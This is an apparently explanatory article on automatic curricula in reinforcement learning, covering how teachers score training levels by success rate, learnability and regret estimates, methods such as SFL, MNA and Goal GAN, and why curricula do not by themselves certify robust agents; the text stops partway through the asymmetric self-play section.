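# Automatic curriculum generation in reinforcement learning, and why it does not certify robust agents

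## Training tasks, curricula and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that picks or builds training tasks as the agent learns, keeping them hard enough to learn from but easy enough to solve sometimes. Researchers have built such curricula for maze solvers, game players, walking robots and, more recently, language models. Many also hope that this training will make agents robust, which roughly means able to cope with situations they did not encounter in training. But faster learning and robustness are different, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

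### Learning to solve a maze

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. An episode is one attempt at a task, lasting until the task ends or time runs out. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Most methods discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls a reward sparse when it appears in only a few of the agent's interactions with its environment.

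One example is the set of mazes in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), which are 16 × 16 grids where each cell is either wall or floor. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 patch around itself, and it can turn left, turn right or step forward. It has 648 steps to reach the goal. If it gets there, its reward is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the step limit it used, so an agent that arrives after 162 steps, a quarter of the limit, earns 0.775. An agent that doesn't reach the goal earns nothing, however close it gets.

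A level is one such maze with every wall, the start and the goal fixed. The level space is the set of all levels that the training software can produce. Here the software puts the start and the goal on the two empty cells that are furthest apart, so the walls determine the whole level. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible wall layouts. No agent will train on more than a tiny fraction of them, so a person or a procedure has to choose which ones to use.

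### When a fixed set of tasks teaches nothing

The simplest choice is to fix a distribution over levels before training and sample from it throughout. This can fail because of how the agent learns. Most of the agents discussed here learn by policy gradients. The algorithm runs the policy, compares each return R with a baseline b (the return it expected, or the average over several attempts), and changes the network's weights in proportion to R − b, so that actions that led to better-than-expected returns become more likely. If every attempt at a maze returns 0, the baseline settles at 0 too, so R − b is 0 and the weights don't change. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, under four common algorithms, a task contributes no gradient when no sampled attempt is correct. If the reward records only success or failure, R − b also becomes 0 when every attempt succeeds.

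*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The code had no bug, but the model could not do the task, so it had no successes to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately set up the same situation. They asked a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, where the star had ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, even after training with each of four algorithms, three of which had features meant to help when reward is scarce, such as credit for intermediate steps or encouragement to vary the attempts. When they filled half of the training set with easier stars, which had five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve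 the hard stars too, without any change to the algorithm.

However, easy stars with two branches of five nodes did not help, and neither did those with five branches of two. In both cases the model mastered the easy half of the mixture and its reward stayed near 0.5. With the two-branch stars, it often explored only two branches before answering, which works on a two-branch star but not on a ten-branch one. An easy task therefore helps only if it exercises the skill that the hard task needs, and a success rate alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

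Random generation can produce both extremes. In *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search for Diverse Video Game* (2022), only 0.2% of the mazes from a purely random generator had a solution. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) pointed out the opposite problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. When a generator scatters a few blocks over an open floor, the blocks seldom line up into walls, so the agent rarely meets anything like a maze.

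A subtler failure appears in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), which adds a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random levels, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The door blocks the way in only a very small subset of levels, and these take the most learning. Larger level spaces make this worse because, as Jiang argues, the chance that a random draw is useful can shrink combinatorially as the design space grows.

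### Domain randomisation and hand-made curricula

Domain randomisation means training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's progress. Robotics engineers rely on it to move a policy from a simulator to a physical machine. They vary masses, friction or lighting in simulation so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting. This can determine whether the controller works on the real machine. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a cart had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Policies trained without randomisation could not get the real pendulum near upright.

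Randomisation is also a stronger baseline in mazes and similar navigation tasks than its early reputation suggests. Dennis and colleagues reported in 2020 that agents trained on random levels solved 0% of their trials on two hard test mazes, Labyrinth and Maze. But in *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the leading automatic curricula did no better than random levels when several simulated robots had to reach their goals without colliding.

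However, the method aims for good average performance over the random draws, which, as Dennis and colleagues note, does not guarantee good performance in a particular hard configuration. Randomising more widely does not fix this. Large random ranges make training diverge, according to *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and *HORIZON* (2026) cites evidence that wider variation in the physics does not always help four-legged robots.

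One response is to start with a narrow range of training conditions and widen it. In the pendulum experiments, the range from which four physical parameters were randomly drawn grew linearly over 500 episodes, from 0 to 10% either side of their nominal values. This is a hand-designed curriculum, a sequence of training tasks arranged to help the agent learn. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes another for a robot hand. Gravity begins at zero and rises to its normal 9.81 m/s² by step 130,000, which presumably keeps the hand from dropping objects while it is still learning to grip. Random pushes begin only then, and they reach full strength at step 170,000.

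Such arrangements can matter a great deal. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained with a structured curriculum reached a 100% success rate on every training budget. On the shorter budget, random sequences of environments reached 10%, or 13% when sorted by complexity. On the longer budget, the random baselines averaged 63%. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen training schemes on five simulated four-legged robots. A terrain curriculum from robotics practice was among the best schemes more often than any other, while randomisation over the full range of terrain was never among the best.

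A schedule tied to the step count ignores the agent's progress, so gravity rises at step 130,000 whether or not the hand has learned to hold anything. Some engineers instead let the agent's success rate trigger the next stage, which makes the curriculum partly automatic. The deeper problem is that the designer has to know what makes a task hard. This is easy for gravity, which is a single number that makes the task harder as it rises, but no one has a similar measure for ordering 10⁷⁷ wall layouts, and the right order may differ from one agent to the next.

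### Teachers, students and regret

In an automatic curriculum, a teacher chooses the tasks and an agent, called the student, trains on them. The teacher could be a scoring formula, a search procedure, or a second neural network. Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and the teacher sets them to suit the current student.

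For that, the teacher needs some measure of where the student stands. The plainest is the success rate, written p, the probability that the current policy solves a given level. Another is regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the return the policy gets there. Writing U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

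If the quickest route through the same maze takes 162 steps, the best return without discounting is 0.775. A student that always reaches the goal but takes 324 steps earns 0.55, so its success rate is 1 and its regret is 0.225. A student that never reaches the goal has a success rate of 0 and a regret of 0.775. If the goal is walled off, the success rate is still 0, but the best achievable return is also 0, so the regret is 0 whatever the student does. Regret is useful to a teacher mainly because it distinguishes mazes that are too hard for this student from impossible ones, even though the success rate is 0 in both cases. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded a teacher simply for making the student score badly, that reward encouraged mazes with unreachable goals.

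Regret depends on the best achievable return, which Rutherford and colleagues stress is unknown in all but the simplest tasks. In practice, teachers use substitute scores, and much of the research on automatic curricula is about which one to use.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim of robust training as a policy that keeps performing well when its environment differs from the one it trained in. That is fine as an aim, but a claim that a finished agent is robust is incomplete until it specifies the policy, the range of situations, and how bad the worst or average result may be.

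The policy has to be one particular set of network weights. Naming the training method is not enough, because runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. In experiments by Gilewicz and colleagues, some runs on one of the robots never produced a policy that could walk.

The situations might be random draws from the level space, a short list of test mazes, or familiar levels with something disturbed. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work on guarantees against small, malicious changes to what the agent observes. For a maze agent, such a guarantee would cover a faulty sensor but not a new arrangement of walls.

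Two agents with the same average success rate can perform very differently on their worst levels. Suppose one agent solves each of 1,000 mazes on 95% of its attempts, while another always solves 950 of them and never solves the other 50. Both average 95%, but on its worst maze the first agent succeeds 95% of the time and the second never does. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) falls between the average and the single worst case. Here it is the mean success rate over a chosen fraction of levels, those where the agent does worst. Over the worst 10% of mazes, the first agent scores 95% and the second 50%.

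People support claims of robustness with four different kinds of evidence, which are easily confused. The easiest to produce is a good average score on levels from the training distribution, which would not distinguish those two agents.

Robustness can also mean a good score on held-out levels, such as Labyrinth, which experimenters use only for testing. This is better evidence of generalisation, because the student cannot have memorised the answer. It can also change which scheme scores best. For three of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues tested, the scheme that led on random terrain did not lead on held-out terrain. But Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, and that a handful of them does not test whether an agent withstands the worst solvable levels, which is what much of this research promises. They prefer to sample thousands of solvable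 levels and report the CVaR. That seems right, although it still tests the agent on only a sample of levels.

Dennis and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised training objective, a game in which the student faces a teacher and a rival agent. Suppose the three reach an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the teacher and rival also cannot do better by changing theirs together. Then the student has a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret over the level space is as small as any policy can make it. This result covers every level, including the worst case, which no finite test does. But it applies to the policy at equilibrium, and a real training run stops when the budget runs out, whether or not it has reached one.

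The fourth kind of support is a certificate. This is a proof or statistical bound, with checkable assumptions, on how one fixed policy performs over a stated set or distribution of situations. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a simple version. If the policy is tested on N independent episodes whose scores lie between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ its true average score is at least the measured average minus (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For example, if a maze agent succeeds in 90% of 1,000 episodes, each on a freshly drawn level, its true success rate over that distribution is at least 85%, with 99% confidence.

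Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, bound the share of tasks on which a policy performs well enough, rather than its average performance across tasks. After choosing a performance threshold B, an evaluator samples tasks and runs the policy many times on each. This gives a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy's expected performance reaches B on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all tasks from the same distribution. In their example, an agent must take five steps along a corridor without slipping. If the chance of a slip is q, which varies from task to task, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − q)⁵. With 250 sampled tasks and 1,000 runs on each, the certified fraction stayed close to the true one at 99% confidence.

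The bound holds regardless of how the policy was produced. A curriculum may produce a policy with a better certificate, but the evidence comes from the evaluation, not the curriculum. The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the tasks were sampled. A robot moved from simulation to the real world may face tasks outside that distribution, a problem Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

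An automatic curriculum could in principle come with any of these four kinds of support, or with none. For each procedure, the question is which of them it provides for the agent it trains.

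## Scoring tasks by how much the agent can learn from them

A teacher needs to rank tasks by how much the student would gain from training on them. It can't observe that gain in advance, so it scores each task using a proxy it can measure now. The choice of proxy matters because some of the most popular ones have turned out to favour levels the student had already mastered.

### Success-rate bands

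The simplest rule keeps a task only if the agent's success rate lies between two limits, say 0.1 and 0.9. Goal GAN, which proposes goals for simulated robots, uses this rule, and POET, which evolves obstacle courses, sets similar limits on the agent's score.

A band is simple because the teacher only needs the agent's success rate, which runs from 0 to 1 on every task. Other measures of difficulty are harder to compare across tasks. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) describes a robot curriculum that first used completion time and then abandoned it. Each sub-task has its own minimum time, so the times had no common scale. An agent that explored before succeeding also looked worse than one that succeeded at once.

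The weakness of a band is that the teacher has to estimate p from a few attempts. A task with p = 0.1 is hard but worth training on, yet the student will fail all of its first eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A teacher that treats zero successes as proof of impossibility would then discard the task. Getting that risk below 5% takes 29 attempts, or 299 for a task with p = 0.01. Similarly, a task with p = 0.9 looks fully mastered after eight attempts 43% of the time. A builder can check for tasks wrongly discarded as impossible by giving the student a few hundred more attempts at a sample of them and counting how many it solves at least once.

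*GenEnv* (2025) replaces the hard limits with a smooth score, exp(−β(p̂ − α)²), where p̂ is the measured success rate, α is the target rate and β sets how quickly the score falls as p̂ moves away from α. A task just outside the old limits now gets a reduced score instead of none, but errors in p̂ still affect the score.

To use fewer attempts, some teachers train a second model to predict p from a description of the task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that if this predictor cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones, it will predict about 0.5 for both, and a teacher looking for p near 0.5 will pick questions from which the agent learns nothing. It therefore trains the predictor on how much the results vary within a group of attempts at the same question.

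### Learnability

That variation has a simple formula. Record a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average result is p. A success differs from the average by 1 − p and happens with probability p, while a failure differs from it by p and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared difference, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A task's learnability score is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the task. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and it is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds.

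The connection with learning comes from R − b, the return minus the baseline, which scales each policy-gradient update. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a baseline equal to p, the average of (R − b)² is exactly p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, nine attempts in ten fail on average, each with an R − b of only −0.1, while the rare success has an R − b of 0.9. At p = 0.5, every attempt has an R − b of 0.5 or −0.5.

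Rutherford and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of p(1 − p), in which p is the chance that the student gets a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. They cite earlier work showing that, in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) maximises the expected improvement at each step.

The exact shape of the curve depends on the algorithm. Several methods for training language models divide R − b by the standard deviation of the results. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the average size of this ratio is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 0.1. A task with p = 0.1 therefore provides 60% of the peak signal, although its learnability is only 36% of the peak.

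In either form, the score is only part of the gradient. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that the gradient also depends on how the student's action probabilities change with its weights, so two tasks with the same p can change the network differently.

Chance causes a more serious failure. In a maze where a door just before the goal opens or stays shut at random with equal odds, a student that walks perfectly to the door still succeeds only half the time. The maze keeps the highest possible learnability score forever, although the student has nothing left to learn from it. A builder would notice that the success rate on such levels stays near 0.5 however often the student trains on them.

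### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids this problem because it measures change. If P(m, π) is the performance of policy π on task m, the progress over n rounds of training is

LP = P(m, πᵢ₊ₙ) − P(m, πᵢ).

For the maze with the random door, LP falls to zero once the student has learned the route. The teacher cannot observe future progress, so it uses recent progress. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) describes the usual estimates, which are moving averages or the slope of a line fitted to recent results. Some methods take the absolute value of the estimate, so that a task the student is forgetting also gets a high score.

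Estimating a change in performance takes more data than estimating performance itself. Suppose the teacher measures the student's success rate on the random-door maze twice, with 20 attempts each time. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.16. The true progress is zero, but the absolute value of the measured progress will average about 0.13, which could easily exceed the real progress on a task the student is slowly learning. Measuring change also requires returning to the same task. This is easy with a fixed list of tasks, but in a space of 10⁷⁷ mazes a random maze practically never comes up twice, so the teacher has to store mazes or group similar ones together.

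Tasks the student has never succeeded at also all show zero progress, including those it is about to learn. Teachers usually deal with this by choosing some tasks at random.

Even a perfect measure of progress would not always identify the best task. Pappalardo and colleagues list three conditions that together make it optimal to choose the task with the greatest expected immediate progress: all tasks matter equally, training on one does not change performance on the others, and training on one does not change how much the student can learn later. The last two rarely hold for a neural network that uses the same weights for every task, and curricula are useful largely because they don't hold. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, for example, training on easier star-shaped graphs made the harder ones learnable.

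Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model, before training, which tasks were likely to help with others, and combined its answers with measured learning progress. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game. When the aim was one particular goal, the student made substantial progress with the combined method in cases where it made little or none with learning progress alone. The gains were modest when the aim was to improve on the whole set and the student had only the game's basic actions.

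*Beyond Solvability* (2026) sorts tasks by how a language model's success on them changes over training, because a single snapshot of solvability is a poor guide to how much the model learns from them. It classed only 41% of the tasks as learnable. Its score, computed before the main training run, gave those tasks 67% of the sampling weight. Recomputing the scores with a second, independently drawn set of probes gave almost the same distribution. Any builder can run a similar check to see how much of a score is noise.

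### Why true regret is usually unknown

Unlike the scores above, regret separates hard levels from impossible ones, but only if it is calculated from the best achievable return on each level. In a simple maze, a shortest-path search can find that return. In most other environments, the teacher would have to train a near-optimal policy for every level it scores. The FARR method does this, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as resource-intensive wherever training takes many interactions. Dennis and colleagues used a second agent's return in place of the best achievable one, but suspected that the resulting regret was very noisy because the second agent's performance is random.

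Even exact regret can be a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from a task. Suppose two mazes look identical from the starting position, but the goal is to the left in one and to the right in the other. The best policy for each maze goes straight to its goal, but no single policy can do that in both, so some regret always remains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a teacher seeking the highest regret can end up sampling only levels like these, so learning stalls even though the student could still improve on other levels.

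### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

The usual stand-ins for regret rely on something most policy-gradient agents already have. This is the value function V, a network trained to predict how much return is still to come. At each step, the quantity

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

is positive if the step went better than V predicted and negative if it went worse. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the later values of δ from each step, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

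PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0),

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later steps get. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with the best return the student has ever had on that level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

Both scores require little extra computation beyond ordinary training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proposed them and describes PVL as highly biased, since its targets depend on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. MaxMC reduces that bias, but R_max estimates the best return well only if the student has already found a good solution.

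A made-up case shows what can go wrong. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ and λ both equal 1. The student sees too little of each maze to tell easy mazes from hard ones, so V is 0.7 everywhere. Any level with p above 0 has at least one recorded success.

| Level | True regret | p(1 − p) | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
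| p = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| p = 0, solvable | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| p = 0, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |

PVL is highest on the level the student has already mastered, and MaxMC scores that level the same as the levels worth training on. These misleading scores come from errors in V. If V correctly predicted p at the start of each level, the student would beat the prediction by 1 − p with probability p, and the first term of PVL would average p(1 − p), the same as learnability.

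### *No Regrets* and Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in JaxNav, where a simulated wheeled robot crosses an 11-metre-square map using laser range readings. They used the best agent trained by prioritised level replay (PLR), which stores high-scoring random levels and trains on them again, to assemble 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again to compute the average PVL and MaxMC of each level.

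On solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so a good stand-in for regret should correlate negatively with success rate. MaxMC and PVL instead correlated positively with it, at 0.61 and 0.51. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and PVL correlated with it only weakly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, since the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

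The levels stored during training showed the same thing. With PLR and PVL, the student's average success rate on the stored levels was 0.85. With MaxMC and ACCEL, a variant of PLR that also makes random edits to stored levels, it was 0.97. Average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02, so the student had little left to learn from most of the supposedly valuable levels.

Their remedy, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures p directly. With the default settings, the teacher draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each without training, and stores the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from the stored levels and half from new random ones. The extra attempts take little time because they need no gradients and run in parallel on a graphics processor. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for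 ACCEL. In a slow simulator, the extra time would matter much more.

The levels that SFL selected in JaxNav had an average learnability of 0.22. When Rutherford and colleagues tested the finished agents on 10,000 random solvable levels, all the methods had similar average success rates, but they differed on the hardest levels. Agents trained on random levels succeeded less than about a tenth of the time on 179 levels, compared with 91 levels for PLR with MaxMC, 85 for ACCEL and 28 for SFL. SFL also had the best CVaR in the multi-robot version of JaxNav, in ordinary mazes and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the game vary too. In the ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed test levels, so testing only on those levels would have missed the difference.

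Two further experiments support the view that the stand-ins for regret are the problem. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL. When Rutherford and colleagues gave the teacher only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the agents did about as well as with SFL. The same score did badly when impossible levels were included, because an impossible level always gets the maximum score of 1.

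Comparison with this near-perfect regret score also shows a weakness in SFL. Agents trained with the regret score solved 27 of the 28 levels on which the SFL agents nearly always failed, each at least 90% of the time. One plausible reason is that SFL gives a score of zero to any level without a success, even if the level is solvable. On 36 other levels, however, the SFL agents almost always succeeded and the agents trained with the regret score almost always failed.

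The exact form of p(1 − p) seems less important than excluding the extremes. Giving every level with 0 < p < 1 the same score did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat PLR and ACCEL. Moving the peak to p = 0.6 slightly improved results in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 did badly.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments with pass/fail outcomes. For other rewards, they suggest scoring a level by the variance of its return over repeated attempts. That would extend the random-door problem to every environment with noisy returns, because a level where the return depends heavily on luck would outrank one where it depends on skill.

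### Better estimates of regret

Mead and colleagues tried to repair the regret estimate instead of abandoning it. They argue that PVL favours the wrong levels, because it gives high scores to levels where the student does better than expected, while the student usually does worse than expected on hard levels. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is high when the student reaches a promising position and then wastes it. Suppose a maze agent carries the key to the locked door, where V is 0.6, then wanders off until V is 0.1. If the predictions are right and the maze has no randomness, some policy could have earned at least 0.6 from the position at the door, so the fall of 0.5 is evidence of regret.

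Over n steps from time t, ignoring discounting, MNA uses

Gₜ = max over j ≤ n of [rewards over the first j steps + V(sₜ₊ⱼ)] − [rewards over all n steps + V(sₜ₊ₙ)].

The first bracket is the best prospect the student had along the way, and the second is what it ended up with. MNA averages this over several values of n and over the whole episode. If V is too optimistic, impossible levels could get a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved, which brings back the problem of the eight failed attempts.

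In ordinary mazes, averaged over eight runs, MNA beat both PVL and MaxMC when used in PLR and in ACCEL. The difference was larger in mazes with a key and a locked door. PLR did extremely poorly there with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it was the best of the methods that rely on random levels. SFL also did poorly in these mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because learnability uses only the final outcome of an episode and ignores what happened on the way. So although SFL succeeded in other environments, p(1 − p) is not the best score everywhere.

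A good score helps only if there are good levels to choose from, and in larger mazes random generation seldom puts the door in the student's path. Mead and colleagues therefore trained a generator, DEGen, that fills in the maze as the student explores it. The generator receives a separate reward, based on MNA, for each newly visible part, so it can learn which choices made the level hard. On 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 training mazes, DEGen clearly outperformed versions of PLR and ACCEL that used the same score, but training took about four times as long.

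*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a different term to PVL: the error of a model that predicts the student's next observation. It also raises the priority of levels where training seems to improve performance on other levels, judged by how far the estimated difficulty of the replayed levels falls after training. On 12 held-out mazes, its mean success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms after the same number of updates, but it used 6% more computing time. One weakness of prediction error is that no model can predict a random door, so the error there never goes away.

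*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's weights, without using regret or value predictions. The score is ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²/α, where α is the step size. For a small step along the true gradient g, the weights change by αg, so the score is α‖g‖², which is about how much the expected return rises. On held-out mazes, the method's average over the middle half of results was 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest competitor.

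A real update uses a noisy estimate of the gradient, though. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation, not as an exact description. At the random door, lucky and unlucky attempts push the weights in opposite directions. The pushes cancel over many attempts, but their squares do not, so the level still gets a positive score.

Chance also distorts the stand-ins for regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that poor estimates can overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness. With the random door, true regret is zero once the student knows the route, because no policy can do better. But MaxMC compares one lucky success with an average of 0.5, so it still gives a score of about 0.5 at the start of the maze. A builder can test for this by training a separate copy of the student on a few of the highest-scoring levels. If the copy's returns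 don't rise, either the scores reflect luck or the levels are still too hard for this student.

### When the student stops learning

A high score can also persist because the student has deteriorated. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied PLR over two billion steps in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. In the most complex configuration, PVL stayed high while learnability and the success rate stayed low, so PLR kept choosing levels the student was not learning to solve. Over the same period, the network's weights grew and the value function got worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed.

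These signs don't establish causation, so Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the student and kept the curriculum rule the same. They capped the size of the weights and had the value function predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. Success rates and returns improved under PLR, SFL and ACCEL. In the most complex puzzles, capping the weights alone accounted for most of the gain under PLR.

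For a builder, the useful signals are therefore the success rate on the levels the teacher selects and the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. If the success rate is close to 1, the teacher is replaying levels the student has mastered, as PLR and ACCEL did in JaxNav. If the success rate is close to 0 and the correlation is falling, changing how levels are scored may not help until the student can learn again.

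## Proposing goals within one environment

A score can only rank tasks the teacher already has. The simplest way to produce new ones is to keep the environment fixed and change the goal, for example by moving the destination in a maze without moving the walls. The best-known teachers of this kind date from 2017 to 2020, and later curricula still use their ideas.

The student usually has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input alongside the observation. One network can then learn to reach many destinations, and practice on one may help with others. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the student a reward of 1 for coming within a set distance of the goal and 0 otherwise. The episode ends on success, so the expected return on a goal is simply the success rate p. Their objective, which they call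 coverage, is the average of p over all goals:

Coverage(π) = average over goals g of P(π reaches g within T steps).

### Goal GAN, step by step

Goal GAN adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Its generator turns random numbers into goals, and its discriminator predicts whether a goal has the right difficulty for the current student.

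1. An untrained policy almost never reaches a random goal. The teacher therefore runs it, records the states it happens to visit, and trains the generator to propose goals like those.
2. In each round, the student trains on a mixture of goals. Two thirds come from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, so that the student doesn't forget how to reach them.
3. The teacher works out the fraction of attempts that succeeded on each goal. It labels the goal good if the fraction lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
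4. The discriminator learns to output 1 for good goals, and −1 for the others and for whatever the generator produces. The generator learns to propose goals for which the discriminator outputs 0, halfway between the two.
5. The teacher adds new goals to the store, but only those some distance from every goal already there, so that the store doesn't fill up with goals from one corner. The next round begins at step 2.

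Most goals get at most four attempts in a round, so with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a good label just means that the student succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Florensa and colleagues point out that any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 would therefore give almost the same curriculum. The chance of such a mixed result is 2p(1 − p) with two attempts, 3p(1 − p) with three, and a little under 4p(1 − p) with four. In effect, Goal GAN was selecting goals roughly by learnability, with the usual errors from small samples.

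Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on enough goals in one area will also reach the other goals in that area, and will occasionally reach goals just outside it, which gives it successes to learn from. They also assume that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably.

The assumptions about nearby goals are weaker in environments with walls, because two points on either side of a wall have similar coordinates but may be a long walk apart. The assumption about reliability fails when success depends on chance, since a goal behind the random door keeps its good label forever. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) makes the more general criticism that middling success does not guarantee progress.

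Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the generator can also fail, because its training is prone to instability and the goals it proposes may drift far from anything reachable. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019) introduced a successor to Goal GAN that explicitly trains the generator to propose goals that are achievable, varied and suited to the current student.

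### The ant and the point mass

The main experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, with eight motorised joints. It had 500 steps to reach any requested point, either in an open 10-metre square or in a U-shaped maze. Averaged over ten runs, Goal GAN raised coverage faster than four baselines. Choosing goals uniformly at random worked very badly because most were impossible or far beyond the student. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal didn't help, since the ant learned to stand still. Asymmetric self-play and an older learning-progress method, SAGG-RIAC, did better than these two.

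In the U-shaped maze, only about 20% of the generated goals had the right difficulty, but that share held steady as the student improved. It seems to have been enough. Florensa and colleagues compared Goal GAN with a teacher that drew random reachable goals and kept only those of the right difficulty. That teacher needed orders of magnitude more attempts to label goals, and its students learned only slightly better. Fitting the generator to every goal the student had tried, regardless of label, slowed learning.

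A second maze had several branching paths, so goals of the right difficulty lay in separate places at once. The student was a point mass, a dot whose velocity the policy set directly. For one policy, coverage rose from 0.014 after the first iteration to 0.53 after 10, 0.78 after 30 and 0.98 after 100.

In another test, the point mass moved in up to six dimensions but could reach only a small part of the space. Goal GAN performed much better than uniform sampling, but the plain distance reward that had failed with the ant worked perfectly because the best route was a straight line. Goal GAN is therefore most useful when the environment stays fixed, coordinates describe the goals, success is easy to check, and distance is a misleading measure of progress.

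### Asymmetric self-play

Goal GAN needs someone to define the space of goals in advance. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) avoided this by having one policy set tasks for another by demonstration. The first policy, Alice, acts for a while and then stops. In the repeat version, the environment resets and the second policy, Bob, must reach the state where Alice stopped, which is always possible because Alice has just done it. In the undo version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and must restore the original state.

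Apart from a scaling constant, the rewards are

R_Bob = −t_B and R_Alice = max(0, t_B − t_A),

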